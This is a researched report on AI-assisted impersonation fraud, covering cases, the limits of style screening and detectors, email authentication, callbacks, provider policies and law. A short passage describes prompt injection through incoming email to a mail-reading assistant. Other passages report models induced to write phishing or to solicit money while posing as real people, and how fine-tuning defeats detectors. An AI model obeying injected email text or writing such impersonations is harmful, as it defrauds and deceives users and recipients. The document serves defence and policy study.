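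The commission had never seen a letter from any of these people, so the comments only had to differ enough from one another to look like the work of separate citizens. Language models can easily produce that variation. An agency that receives a thousand different letters under real names now has little chance of spotting the fakes from the wording, and would have to ask the people named whether they wrote them.

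### What AI supplied in each case

AI can help an impersonator by writing fluent text, sustaining a persona (a role such as busy executive or admiring editor), supplying knowledge about the people involved, or imitating the named person's writing style. The last column of the table covers only style imitation.

| Case | Name used | What AI apparently supplied | Named person's own manner of writing |
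|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice emails, August 2026 | Real executives | Layout, probably fluent text | No, largely one script for everyone |
| Alleged $129 million fraud | Real executives and lawyers | Voices and faces for a persona | Not alleged in the accounts of the indictment |
| Messages in the FBI's 2025 warnings | Real officials | Voices for a persona | No specific claim |
| Rubio impostor, 2025 | Real official | Voice and text | Alleged, with no published text |
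| HarperCollins editor, September 2026 | Real editor | Fluent text, knowledge of the recipient | No |
| Epstein emails, October 2026 | Real author | Fluent text, persona, knowledge of the recipient | No sign of it |
| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Real researchers | Promotion of the institute | Not needed |
| Russian research center, October 2026 | Invented identity | Fake documents and audio scripts | Unknown for the documents |
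| Iranian bylines, October 2026 | Seven invented journalists | Persona, edited articles, comments | Nobody to imitate |
| Supposed immigrants, June 2026 | Invented people | Persona and probably comments | Nobody to imitate |

Seven of the ten cases used real people's names. Of those seven, only the Rubio case includes an allegation that the impostor copied the person's writing style, and no case has public evidence that would let anyone check whether the style was copied. These are prominent cases from two years, not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often impostors copy a person's style.

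Knowledge about the recipient was more common. The scammers in Strauss's account used models to find out about an author's book, much as Heiding and colleagues had software research the people in their phishing trial. None of these accounts describes a model using the impersonated person's private messages, which made the best imitations in the chat experiments possible.

### Hidden or rare

Criminals may imitate people's writing much more often than these cases suggest. Victims report losing money to a fake supplier or boss, and they probably would not have paid if they had noticed anything odd in the writing style. As in the murder cases, the most successful imitations are therefore the least likely to be discovered. Companies may also prefer not to report their losses.

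Unreported losses are certainly large, but the available estimates don't help measure losses from imitation. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that online scams and crimes truly cost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud ($6.3 billion, compared with the FBI's $893 million) and cryptocurrency are also about seven times the FBI's figures. The federation seems to have multiplied every category by the same number, so the $6.3 billion has all the faults of the FBI's AI label and adds no information about AI.

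Other evidence suggests that imitation really is rare, at least in mass fraud. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that one automated campaign in the second quarter of 2026 reached more than 67,000 people in 42,000 organizations in under three hours, an average of fewer than two people per organization. To write each email in the real boss's style, the criminals would have needed samples from up to 42,000 bosses, most of whom publish nothing, whereas a template costs almost nothing and works on enough people.

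Reported losses from business email compromise have also grown slowly. FBI reports put them at about $2.7 billion in 2022, before most criminals had access to a good chatbot, and the 2025 figure is only about 11% higher. Reported losses from all internet crime doubled over the same period, from $10.3 billion to $20.9 billion. If models had made impostors far more convincing to colleagues, the effect should appear in the business email compromise losses. Better company defenses could have hidden it, though, and a few excellent imitations would not noticeably change a total this large.

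In these cases, impostors choose relationships in which the recipient has little idea how the sender writes, so they get the authority of a real name without the risk of sounding wrong. The accounts clerk rarely hears from the chief executive, and the author has never met the editor. Jo's case is different, because she has read the site manager's emails for years.

Imitation could be common but unnoticed in fraud like Jo's, which comes from a hijacked mailbox. The criminal already has the owner's past emails, and a model can read them in minutes. In the older study by Ho and colleagues, most hijackers sent generic messages despite having this access, but they had to write them themselves. No published count covers what hijackers have done since models made imitation easy.

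Investigators could find out how often criminals imitate the writing of the person they impersonate. When a company discovers a hijacked mailbox, it has both the fraudulent emails and years of genuine ones, which is what authorship verification requires. An analyst could run the same test on several hundred such cases from before and after 2023, comparing cases with similar amounts of text. A rise in fraudulent emails that resemble the owner's writing would be the first real measure of this imitation. Seized computers could provide more direct evidence, such as a folder of someone's old emails next to a model's drafts in the same voice.

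## How well the defenses work

Jo's firm could have checked four things about the email: whether it read like the site manager, whether a model wrote it, whether it came from his account, and whether he really wanted the money sent. Better imitation makes the first two checks harder, but it doesn't affect the last one if Jo phones him to confirm.

### Software that learns how each employee writes

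Authorship verification usually begins after someone has questioned a text, but style screening makes a similar comparison for every message. *That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes IdentityMailer, a system that screens a company's outgoing email to catch hijacked accounts. It learns how each employee writes (344 function words and phrases, punctuation, spacing), how they put a message together (time of day, signature, links) and whom they write to. It compares each employee's emails with an equal number by colleagues and outsiders, so habits that everyone in the company shares have little weight. If a new email doesn't fit, the system sends a code to the employee's phone and holds the email until the employee enters the code.

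The researchers tested IdentityMailer on the emails of 148 Enron employees. For someone who had sent 1,000 emails, it challenged about one genuine email in 12 and blocked about 90% of forged ones. After 8,000 emails, it challenged one in 58 and blocked 96%. The researchers suggest that one challenge in 30 emails would be tolerable. Corporate users sent about 33 emails a day at the time, so one in 12 would mean nearly three challenges a day.

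Much of this accuracy came from habits other than writing. Using writing habits alone, the system challenged 22% of genuine emails from people who had sent 1,000 emails, and still 9.8% from people who had sent 8,000. Half of the Enron emails had fewer than 100 words, and earlier research had put the minimum for reliable identification at about 250 words.

The other habits would also be little help against Jo's impostor. The site manager writes to her every day, so she would not be an unusual recipient. Timing is a weak clue too, because *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) found that only 18 of 165 attacks from hijacked accounts in regular use were sent outside the owner's normal emailing hours. The system would therefore have to judge the email to Jo mostly on style, where it makes the most mistakes.

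Stringhini and Thonnard also tried to evade their own system. They adjusted 546 real spear-phishing emails so that each used the victim's 20 most common function and business words as often as the victim did, and scheduled them to be sent at the victim's busiest hour to the victim's most frequent contact. On average, 8.4% more emails got through, which would lower detection from 90% to about 82%. For 65 of the 148 employees, the changes made the emails easier to catch. The researchers attribute this to the limits of a single stolen mailbox, which shows an attacker which habits are common in the victim's writing, but not which ones distinguish the victim from colleagues. A current model can imitate whole sentences instead of adjusting 20 word counts, so detection is probably below 82% now.

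Recipients can also screen emails, which would help if the impostor posed as the roofing supplier. *EmailProfiler* (Duman, Kalkan Cakmakci and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool of the same name that builds a profile of anyone who has sent the user at least 50 emails. It uses 199 features of style and 23 others, including details from the headers, the technical lines that record how an email traveled. Twenty academics ran it on their own mailboxes, producing 215 profiles. Accuracy averaged 93% but ranged from 67% to 100%. The test used ordinary emails from other people, so it did not measure resistance to imitation. Several header details would also match if the fraudster used the genuine account.

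Gascon, Ullrich and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Between The Lines*, profiled the structure of emails rather than their wording, including the order of the header lines, how the mail program encodes attachments, and the servers each email passed through. On more than 700,000 emails, their method caught 90% of messages that forged a known sender's address, with fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 emails. It fails if the attacker has complete emails from that sender as the recipient received them. An attacker who sends from the genuine account would also reproduce much of the structure without trying.

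Dube (2025), in *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation*, trained a small neural network on 369 emails from each of two Enron employees and reported accuracy of 97% to 99%. Across four tests, the network rejected between 3% and 5.5% of the employee's genuine emails, which is the error that matters most in screening. Overall accuracy was higher because most of the test emails were not genuine, and the network caught nearly all of those. They were also easy to catch; some, for example, were the employee's own emails, which GPT-4 had rewritten in the tone of the *New York Times*, replacing "Thanks" and "FYI" with "Dear" and "Sincerely". Dube leaves testing against deliberate imitation to future work.

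### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a company screens 100,000 messages sent in its employees' names, and one is an impersonation. The screening system catches 95% of impersonations and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. It will probably flag the impersonation, but it will also flag about 1,000 genuine messages, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be correct.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. An alert is 95 times more probable for an impersonation than for a genuine message (95% divided by 1%), and the odds that a message is an impersonation are 1 to 99,999 before any alert. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 1,050 that an alert is correct. Catching every impersonation would barely improve these odds, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.001% would make about half of the alerts correct.

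One attack in 100,000 emails is a realistic rate. Ho and colleagues found 1,902 lateral phishing emails among 113 million, or about one in 59,000, but they chose a quarter of their 92 organizations because those had reported such attacks. Only 40 of the 1,902 contained a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment instead of a link, or about one in 2.8 million emails.

The next table applies published error rates to the same 100,000 messages. The researchers tested against different kinds of attack, so the table can help estimate the burden of false alarms but can't show which system is best.

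| System | Attacks caught | Genuine messages flagged | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| IdentityMailer, 1,000 past emails | 90% | 8.3% | 8,300 | 1 in 9,300 |
| IdentityMailer, 8,000 past emails | 96% | 1.7% | 1,700 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Dube's network | 99.5% | 4.1% | 4,100 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Gascon and colleagues' structure profiles | 90% | Under 0.01% | Under 10 | At least 1 in 12 |
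| Ho and colleagues' link detector | 87% | Under 0.0004% | Under 0.4 | At least 2 in 3 |

Ho and colleagues put IdentityMailer's false alarm rate at 1% to 10%, which they call untenable. Their own detector checks only emails with links, partly by looking at how many people each one went to, and doesn't analyze writing style. Jo's email had one recipient and no link, so the detector would have missed it.

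A forensic case starts from much higher odds of impersonation than a filter faces. If login records and other evidence already put the chance of impersonation at 20%, further evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 95 would raise it to 96%. The analyst may also have a month of disputed emails and several days to study them, whereas a filter must judge one short message almost at once.

A company could make more of its alerts real by checking style only when an email asks for a payment to a new account. If one such email in 200 were fraudulent, about one alert in three would be real. But with only 200 such emails, the company could phone the sender about every one and not need the style check. Similarly, IdentityMailer relies on a code on the employee's phone to stop a fraudster after an alert, and a company could require that code for every payment request, whatever its style.

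The email security company Proofpoint claims that AI models can match a person's writing style, signature and conversation history, making filters that look for unusual behavior less useful (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). Proofpoint promotes a rival method, which judges what a message is trying to get the reader to do. In its main example, more than 30 real estate agents at one company received different questions about different properties, all leading to the same request to join a video meeting. The example involves no imitation, since the senders were strangers to the agents and there was no earlier style to compare.

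### AI-text detectors and watermarks

A company could flag messages that a model wrote, but many honest senders now use models too. Mail programs offer to draft replies, which helps people who are short of time or writing in a second language. The Columbia and Barracuda researchers found that detectors flagged about 14% of the business email compromise they examined in April 2025. If detectors also flagged 10% of a firm's honest email, a flag would be only 1.4 times as likely on a fraudulent email as on an honest one. If they flagged more than 14% of honest email, a flag would be slight evidence that the email was genuine.

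Mikros reports that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated at high rates, and that swapping letters for look-alike characters can defeat them. Their worst weakness against impersonation is fine-tuning. The commercial detectors that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested missed almost every passage by a model fine-tuned on one author. Error rates also go out of date with each new model.

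A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider adds to text as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half differently before each word, and the model favors one half. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count how many words came from the favored halves. In text without the watermark, about 50% would by chance.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of words from the favored halves of the vocabulary from 50% to 75%. In a 200-word email, about 150 words would come from those halves, compared with about 100 by chance, and an unmarked email would almost never score that high. In a 20-word text asking for money, about 15 words would come from them, compared with about 10 by chance. A cutoff of 15 would catch about 62% of watermarked texts and wrongly flag 2% of unmarked ones, a higher false alarm rate than in the screening example.

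Text also carries a watermark only if the provider adds one. The most successful imitations in the chat experiments by Shi and colleagues came from a small, openly available model, and people who run such a model themselves can leave the watermark out. Rewording the text weakens the watermark too.

Legitimate use of AI to draft emails also undermines style screening. Stringhini and Thonnard warn that an executive whose assistant writes some of the emails will trigger false alarms, and suggest learning a separate profile for each person who uses the account. If the site manager's assistant is a chatbot, the system would have to learn the chatbot's ordinary style as one of the account's profiles. A fraudster using the same chatbot could then match that profile without any samples of the manager's writing.

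### The account and the address

Three standards help a mail server check where an email came from. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a company publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), its server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the company ask other servers to reject mail that fails. Together they can stop a stranger from using the site manager's exact address.

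Email authentication checks cannot stop a stranger who registers a look-alike address, because they will correctly confirm that the email came from that address. A scammer can also put a familiar name beside an unrelated address, and many people read only the name. In August, fraudsters used several outside services to send a million invoice emails in executives' names, according to Smalley (2026) in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*.

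An email from a hijacked account passes all three checks because it really does come from the domain it claims to come from. Stringhini and Thonnard found valid SPF or DKIM records for 17,473 (40%) of 43,274 malicious emails that a security company's system had failed to detect. They treat these as coming from hijacked accounts, although criminals may have sent some from their own domains.

Low uptake used to be another weakness. In 2018, fewer than 5% of the emails that Gascon and colleagues collected had DKIM headers or personal digital signatures. The share is probably much higher now, because Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024.

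Phishing-resistant login protects the account itself. An attacker can collect a password or a texted code through a fake login page and use it immediately. A passkey or physical security key responds only to the genuine site, so a fake page gets nothing the attacker can reuse. This would block the main route that Ho and colleagues describe. The recent phishing links they examined led to fake Office 365 login pages, and they estimate that at least 11% of the hijackers took over another employee's account.

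Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys. The figure is the company's own, but it counts lost accounts, which is a better measure than clicked links. Security keys do not help if malicious software is already running on the owner's computer, or if the impostor writes from a look-alike address and never needs to log in.

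S/MIME and PGP let people sign email with their own keys, whereas DKIM authenticates only the company's mail server. A thief who has only the site manager's password cannot sign as him unless the mail service also stores his key. But few people sign their email, so nobody is alarmed when a signature is missing. Signing would protect Jo only if the site manager signed everything and she refused unsigned requests.

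### Checking the request

A phone call or other out-of-band check would have saved Jo, but replying to the email would not have been enough. Recipients wrote back to 107 of the hijacked accounts that Ho and colleagues studied, and 27 of the hijackers replied to reassure them. One wrote, "Yes, have you checked it yet?" Thirty hijackers also deleted phishing emails or replies within 30 seconds, so an account's owner might never see colleagues' questions.

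It also matters who makes the call and where the number comes from. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the impostors supplied the name of the lawyer to call. A criminal can use a cloned voice on Jo by calling her or giving her a number to call. If she dials the number saved in her phone, she reaches the real site manager, unless the criminal has taken over his phone too. But the email set a three o'clock deadline for the payment, and Jo might give up on reaching him if he didn't answer.

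The argument for calling back rests on this reasoning and on individual incidents, such as Poldrack's inquiry to Epstein's office. A company could measure the effect by sending fake payment requests to its own staff and requiring a randomly chosen half of its departments to call before paying.

Second approval means that one person cannot release a payment alone. The insurer Travelers recommends it, along with login that requires more than a password, in a 2022 guide that *PiMRef* (2025) cites. It works better when the second person checks the request independently. Suppose each of two clerks would approve one fraudulent request in ten. If the second clerk checks independently, about one in a hundred gets through. If the second clerk only reads the email that the first one forwarded, the rate stays closer to one in ten, because whatever fooled the first will probably fool the second. A second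 check worked when the back office stopped the investment bank's wire. The rule also helps when an impostor tells Jo to keep a deal to herself, because the system won't pay without a second signature.

In late 2024, the FBI advised families to agree on a passphrase. A mother who gets a text from her daughter's supposed new phone could ask for it, and an impostor who has never seen it could not produce it, however well they imitate the daughter's writing. A passphrase works only if nobody has written it down where the impostor can search, so the family should choose it in person and change it after each use by text. People may also forget it or be too worried to ask for it. No one has measured how well passphrases work in real emergencies.

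A checking question needs no preparation. In the chats run by Shi and colleagues, questions about the present exposed the models. If a thief had access to the mailbox, Jo would have to ask about something that she and the site manager had only discussed aloud.

### What training adds

Many companies rely on training their staff to recognize fake messages. In embedded training, the company sends simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, four randomly chosen groups got different kinds of lesson after clicking, while a control group saw an error page. The trained groups fell for the simulated emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Some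 emails drew clicks from 1% or 2% of staff and others from more than 30%, so the choice of email mattered far more than the training. Staff who had just finished their compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it months before.

One reason is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the lessons. People who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than people who had left one unfinished. Careful people may be more likely to finish, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers argue against this because completing a static page brought no similar benefit. But interactive lessons took more effort to complete, so finishing one may be a better sign that someone is careful.

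*Phishing in Organizations*, which followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months, found that embedded training did not make people more resistant to phishing and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a study of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm, also found training ineffective.

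*Breaking Bad Email Habits* examines why some people repeatedly click on simulated phishing emails. At a large university, employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. Clicking and then seeing a lesson seems to have raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, although lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove the increase. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the data can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without consequences.

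Training staff to report phishing may help more than training them not to click. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly, and that people kept reporting over long periods. This helps when hundreds of colleagues receive similar emails, but Jo's impostor wrote to only one person, so nobody could have warned her.

The San Diego trial also tested only emails with links, so its results may not carry over to a request for money written in a familiar style. Training people to look for clumsy wording would probably help least against a good imitation. A rule that Jo must call before changing any bank details does not depend on her noticing anything.

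### Protecting old messages

Deleting old email would leave a mailbox thief with fewer facts about the site manager's work, but it would do less to protect his style. A model can imitate it from a few samples in a prompt, and most people he writes to already have that many. A long archive is more useful for fine-tuning.

AI assistants that can search a person's email give thieves another way into the archive. A thief who gets into the assistant's account can ask what the site manager has been discussing with the roofing supplier, without reading years of email. If the assistant can also send messages, the thief can send them from the person's account. An outsider may not need to log in, because a model can follow text in an incoming email as if it were an instruction from its user, a weakness known as prompt injection. Users can reduce the risk by limiting which folders the assistant can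 read and approving each message before it goes out.

Style screening creates profiles of people's writing that would be useful to an impersonator. IdentityMailer needs to keep only measurements of each email, not the text. Duman and colleagues propose that people upload their profiles to a trusted server, so that the mail program of someone they have never written to can check a first email against the profile. They would limit the number of queries to stop anyone from reconstructing a profile by trial and error. Theft of the profiles would be more serious, because they record the habits that distinguish a person's writing from other people's. The attackers in the IdentityMailer test did not know these habits.

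| Defense | What it checks | Does better imitation weaken it? | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender-style screening | Writing, timing and recipients | Yes | IdentityMailer blocked 90% of forgeries and challenged 1 genuine email in 12; on style alone, it challenged 22% |
| Email structure profiles | Headers, formatting and route | No, but a stolen account does | 90% caught, under 1 false alarm in 10,000 (Gascon and colleagues) |
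| AI-text detectors | Machine origin | Yes, especially fine-tuning | Two detectors flagged 91–97% of prompted passages and 0–3% of fine-tuned ones |
| Watermarks | Machine origin | No, but the provider must add them | In the worked example, 62% caught and 2% false alarms at 20 words |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Sending domain | No | 40% of malicious emails that one system missed had valid SPF or DKIM |
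| Phishing-resistant login | Who can open the account | No | Google's claim: no phished work accounts among 85,000 staff |
| Signed messages | The writer's key | No | Under 5% of emails had DKIM or a personal signature in 2018 |
| Call to a known number | The request | No | Individual cases |
| Second approval | The request | Only if both people rely on the same message | Individual cases, including one stopped wire |
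| Family passphrase | A shared secret | No | Unmeasured |
| Checking question | Knowledge nobody has written down | No, but access to recent messages does | Questions about the present reliably exposed models in chats |
| Embedded training | The reader's judgment | Probably | 1.7 points fewer failures in a randomized trial |
| Limiting access to old mail | Samples and facts | Yes, if models need fewer samples | Fine-tuned models passed in 25% of chats with 500 examples, 44% with a full history |

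## What providers' rules and the law say

The defenses open to Jo's firm did not involve the company whose model may have written the email. That company might have refused to write it, but it would have seen only a request for an email in the site manager's style, perhaps with a few of his old messages attached. The site manager could have sent the same request himself. Most providers therefore forbid using the text to deceive but do not restrict imitating a person's style.

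### Deception and consent

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI doesn't define impersonation, but its place in that list suggests that it must involve deceiving someone. A separate privacy rule covers using a person's "likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice" without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of likeness, but the word "likeness" ordinarily refers to how someone looks, so the rule probably doesn't cover features of writing style such as punctuation. A student who has a model write an essay in the student's own style isn't impersonating anyone, but OpenAI bans this separately as academic dishonesty.

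Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A writer may therefore publish a Hemingway pastiche under his own name, but not sell it as a lost manuscript. The policy also bans phishing, tools for "scaled impersonation", and political content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet. A forged leak from a ministry would probably break several of these rules.

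Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 similarly bans impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. In January 2025, the rules of xAI, the maker of Grok, relied mostly on existing law. They forbade fraud and violations of a person's right of publicity, the legal right over commercial use of one's name and likeness.

Meta's license for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, forbids impersonating someone "without consent, authorization, or legal right".

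Rules about consent and rules about deception usually prohibit the same messages, but not always. If a chief executive lets a chatbot answer his staff in his name without telling anyone, Meta's impersonation rule doesn't apply because he has consented, although Meta separately forbids presenting the model's output as human-written. Anthropic's rule does apply, because it also covers convincing people that "they are interacting with a human when they are not". Anthropic allows an open parody of the same man written against his wishes. Meta's license allows it only if the parodist has a "legal right", which parodists in the United States often have.

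Police officers who take over an abuse victim's account to keep talking to the suspect are impersonating a real person, sometimes a child. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for some government use in their rules. OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any law enforcement use, and Anthropic may sign contracts with some government customers that adjust its restrictions to their public duties.

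The two companies publish usage policies for customers and also documents about how their models should behave. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists respect for creators among the platform rules, which developers and users can't override. OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, in August 2026 (according to its *Model Release Notes*) and again in October.

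The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a short list of things the model must never do. Impersonation isn't on it, so Claude has to use judgment. One exercise in the constitution is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best reply for all of them together. Most people who ask for an email in the style of attached samples are probably writing as themselves.

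### Artists' styles

OpenAI is stricter about pictures. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it made the model refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. It still allowed the styles of whole studios, and users redrew their family photos in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also required users to get a real person's explicit consent before editing a picture of them.

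GPT-4o did not similarly refuse to imitate prose. It imitated living novelists for Chakrabarty and colleagues, who could also fine-tune it on the novelists' books. OpenAI's current usage policies do not require a living author's consent to such imitation.

The chief executive of Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, said in 2024 that it didn't accept prompts that refer to specific artists. The singer Jason Isbell and several other musicians have still brought a proposed class action accusing Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. A similar filter for text would catch a request that mentions Hemingway but miss one in which a fraudster pastes in a site manager's emails without naming him.

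| Company and date | What it restricts | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Impersonation, listed with fraud and deceit | Deception |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Confusing use of a likeness without consent | Consent and deception together |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Impersonation that misleads people about who wrote something | Deception |
| Google, December 2024 | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Deception |
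| xAI, January 2025 | Fraud and violations of publicity rights | Existing law |
| Meta, Llama 3 license | Impersonation without consent or legal right | Consent |
| OpenAI, images, March 2025 | Pictures in the style of a living artist | Style |
| Suno, music, 2024 | Prompts that refer to a specific artist | Name |

### What models do when someone asks

When researchers have asked models to write as particular people, the models have mostly done so. All six models that Gupta and Ishihara tested wrote reviews in the style of private individuals. Nothing in the task suggested fraud, so this was within their makers' rules. Perplexity, an AI search service, repeatedly refused the same task. Its product can run on other companies' models, so the refusals may have come from Perplexity's own instructions or filters, but nobody has shown which.

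In a study by Herbold and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote debate answers as 112 British public figures. This is closer to a problem case, because a reader could easily mistake such an answer for a real quotation. The researchers had an honest purpose, but a model would have had trouble telling it from a dishonest one.

Models have also helped with requests that their makers plainly forbid. Shi and colleagues found that the models they tested could be made to ask for money while playing a real person, and Reuters reporters got several chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. These models are now at least a year old. No published test appears to measure how often current models refuse to write as a named private individual, or whether they refuse more often when the message asks for money.

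A more general audit, *SpecEval* (2025), compared the behavior of 16 models from six companies with the companies' own written rules. In the main comparison, each model answered test requests and then judged whether its own answers followed its maker's rules. Anthropic's models followed their rules best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. The scores could be too high, because a model that misunderstands a rule when it answers will probably misunderstand it again when it judges. The averages also don't show how often a model follows the impersonation rule.

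Meta can ban impersonation in Llama's license, but it can't see the requests people send to copies they have downloaded and run on their own computers.

### Laws against deceiving people

If American federal law applies, Jo's impostor committed wire fraud. The offense covers schemes to get money through false statements sent electronically, and the maximum sentence is normally twenty years. Prosecutors would have to prove that the impostor deliberately lied about the roofing supplier's bank account, but not that the email sounded like the site manager.

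The three men in the alleged $129 million fraud also face charges of aggravated identity theft, which adds two years in prison for using another person's "means of identification" in certain crimes. The statute's examples include names, account numbers, fingerprints and voice prints. Writing style isn't listed, though Nini and colleagues call grammar a behavioral biometric. Whether style counts hardly matters in practice, because an impostor almost always uses the person's name as well.

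Style matters a little more under state laws on online impersonation. In California it is a crime to "credibly" impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if another person did believe it, or reasonably would. A close imitation of the site manager's emails would help prove credibility, although a prosecutor could also point to his hijacked account. The Texas law covers sending messages under another person's "name or persona" with intent to harm or defraud, and a court might find that a persona includes a manner of writing. Neither law prohibits imitation without a harmful purpose.

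An FTC rule in force since April 2024 prohibits falsely posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, or claiming a false connection with one. The agency can seek refunds and civil penalties in court. The chief executive's email asking for a payment would break the rule, and the site manager's probably would too. The text from the supposed daughter would not, because the rule doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to them. It also proposed making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their product for impersonation, which might have covered AI companies. It had adopted neither change by mid-2025. Neither the existing rule nor the proposal depends on whether the impostor writes like the person.

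The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure under rules that were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Providers must mark the text their systems generate in a way that software can detect, although the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to give systems already on the market more time. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

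Neither duty depends on whose style the text is in. The email to Jo was private, so only the marking requirement could have helped her, but marks in short emails are weak, and criminals would be unlikely to choose a system that adds them. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video but not text. A cloned recording of a minister therefore needs a label in most cases, while a forged letter in the minister's style comes under the narrower rule for public-interest text, which has an exception for human review.

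### Copyright

These laws protect Jo. The site manager has an interest too, since someone imitated his writing to steal from a colleague, but copyright gives him very little help.

American copyright law protects the particular words of a work, but not ideas, methods or an author's general style. The manager, or his employer, holds the copyright in his emails, so anyone who reproduced long passages from them could be liable. In 1987 a federal appeals court stopped a biography of J. D. Salinger that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. A new letter in Salinger's manner that borrowed none of his sentences would not have raised the same claim. This distinction matters for Gemini because it copied hundreds of sentences when Gupta and Ishihara asked it for imitations, although many were too short or ordinary to protect.

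In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance. It declined to recommend protection for artists' styles, which artists had also requested. However, it noted that a text written "in the style of" an author can infringe copyright if it repeats protected parts of a particular work. It also thought that training a model on an author's works to imitate them might sometimes support an infringement claim.

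That last possibility depends on fair use, the defense that allows some copying without permission. One factor is whether the copying harms the market for the original, and in June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about how this applies to AI. William Alsup rejected authors' complaint about a flood of competing books, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competitors. Vince Chhabria thought such a flood could often defeat a fair use defense, but the plaintiffs in his case had offered too little evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues present their results as evidence on this question, because readers preferred their fine-tuned models' passages to those of trained writers.

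If courts accept Chhabria's argument, novelists may gain an indirect way to stop commercial imitation of their style. The argument would not help someone like the site manager, whose emails have no market to harm.

### Name, voice and likeness

The right of publicity is more promising, because it protects identity instead of particular works. More than 30 American states have a statute on it, according to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026). New York's bars using a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade without written consent. California's adds photographs and signatures, but neither statute's list includes writing style.

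Judges in California have sometimes gone beyond the list. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a Ford commercial in which one of her former backup singers imitated her. Ford's advertising agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. The court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can be unlawful. The nearest equivalent in prose would be an advertisement written in a famous columnist's unmistakable style, but no published ruling appears to have held one unlawful. Schneider, who advises companies, treats copying a recognizable person's writing style as a legal risk even when the person isn't named, because courts have accepted claims where the public would clearly recognize the person.

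Publicity law has two limits for ordinary people. Midler won because her voice was famous, whereas very few people would recognize a site manager's prose. The law also deals with commercial exploitation. New York's statute generally excludes news, commentary, satire and creative work, and artists in California have a defense if they add enough new material.

Recent laws and bills have concentrated on voices and faces. Tennessee protected people against AI voice clones in 2024, and in October 2025 California extended its statute to digital replicas. Voice actors have had some success under older law. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say that employees of Lovo, an AI voice company, hired them through the freelancing website Fiverr without revealing who they worked for, and that Lovo then sold clones of their voices. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that a New York federal court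 let their contract and publicity claims go ahead but dismissed their federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims.

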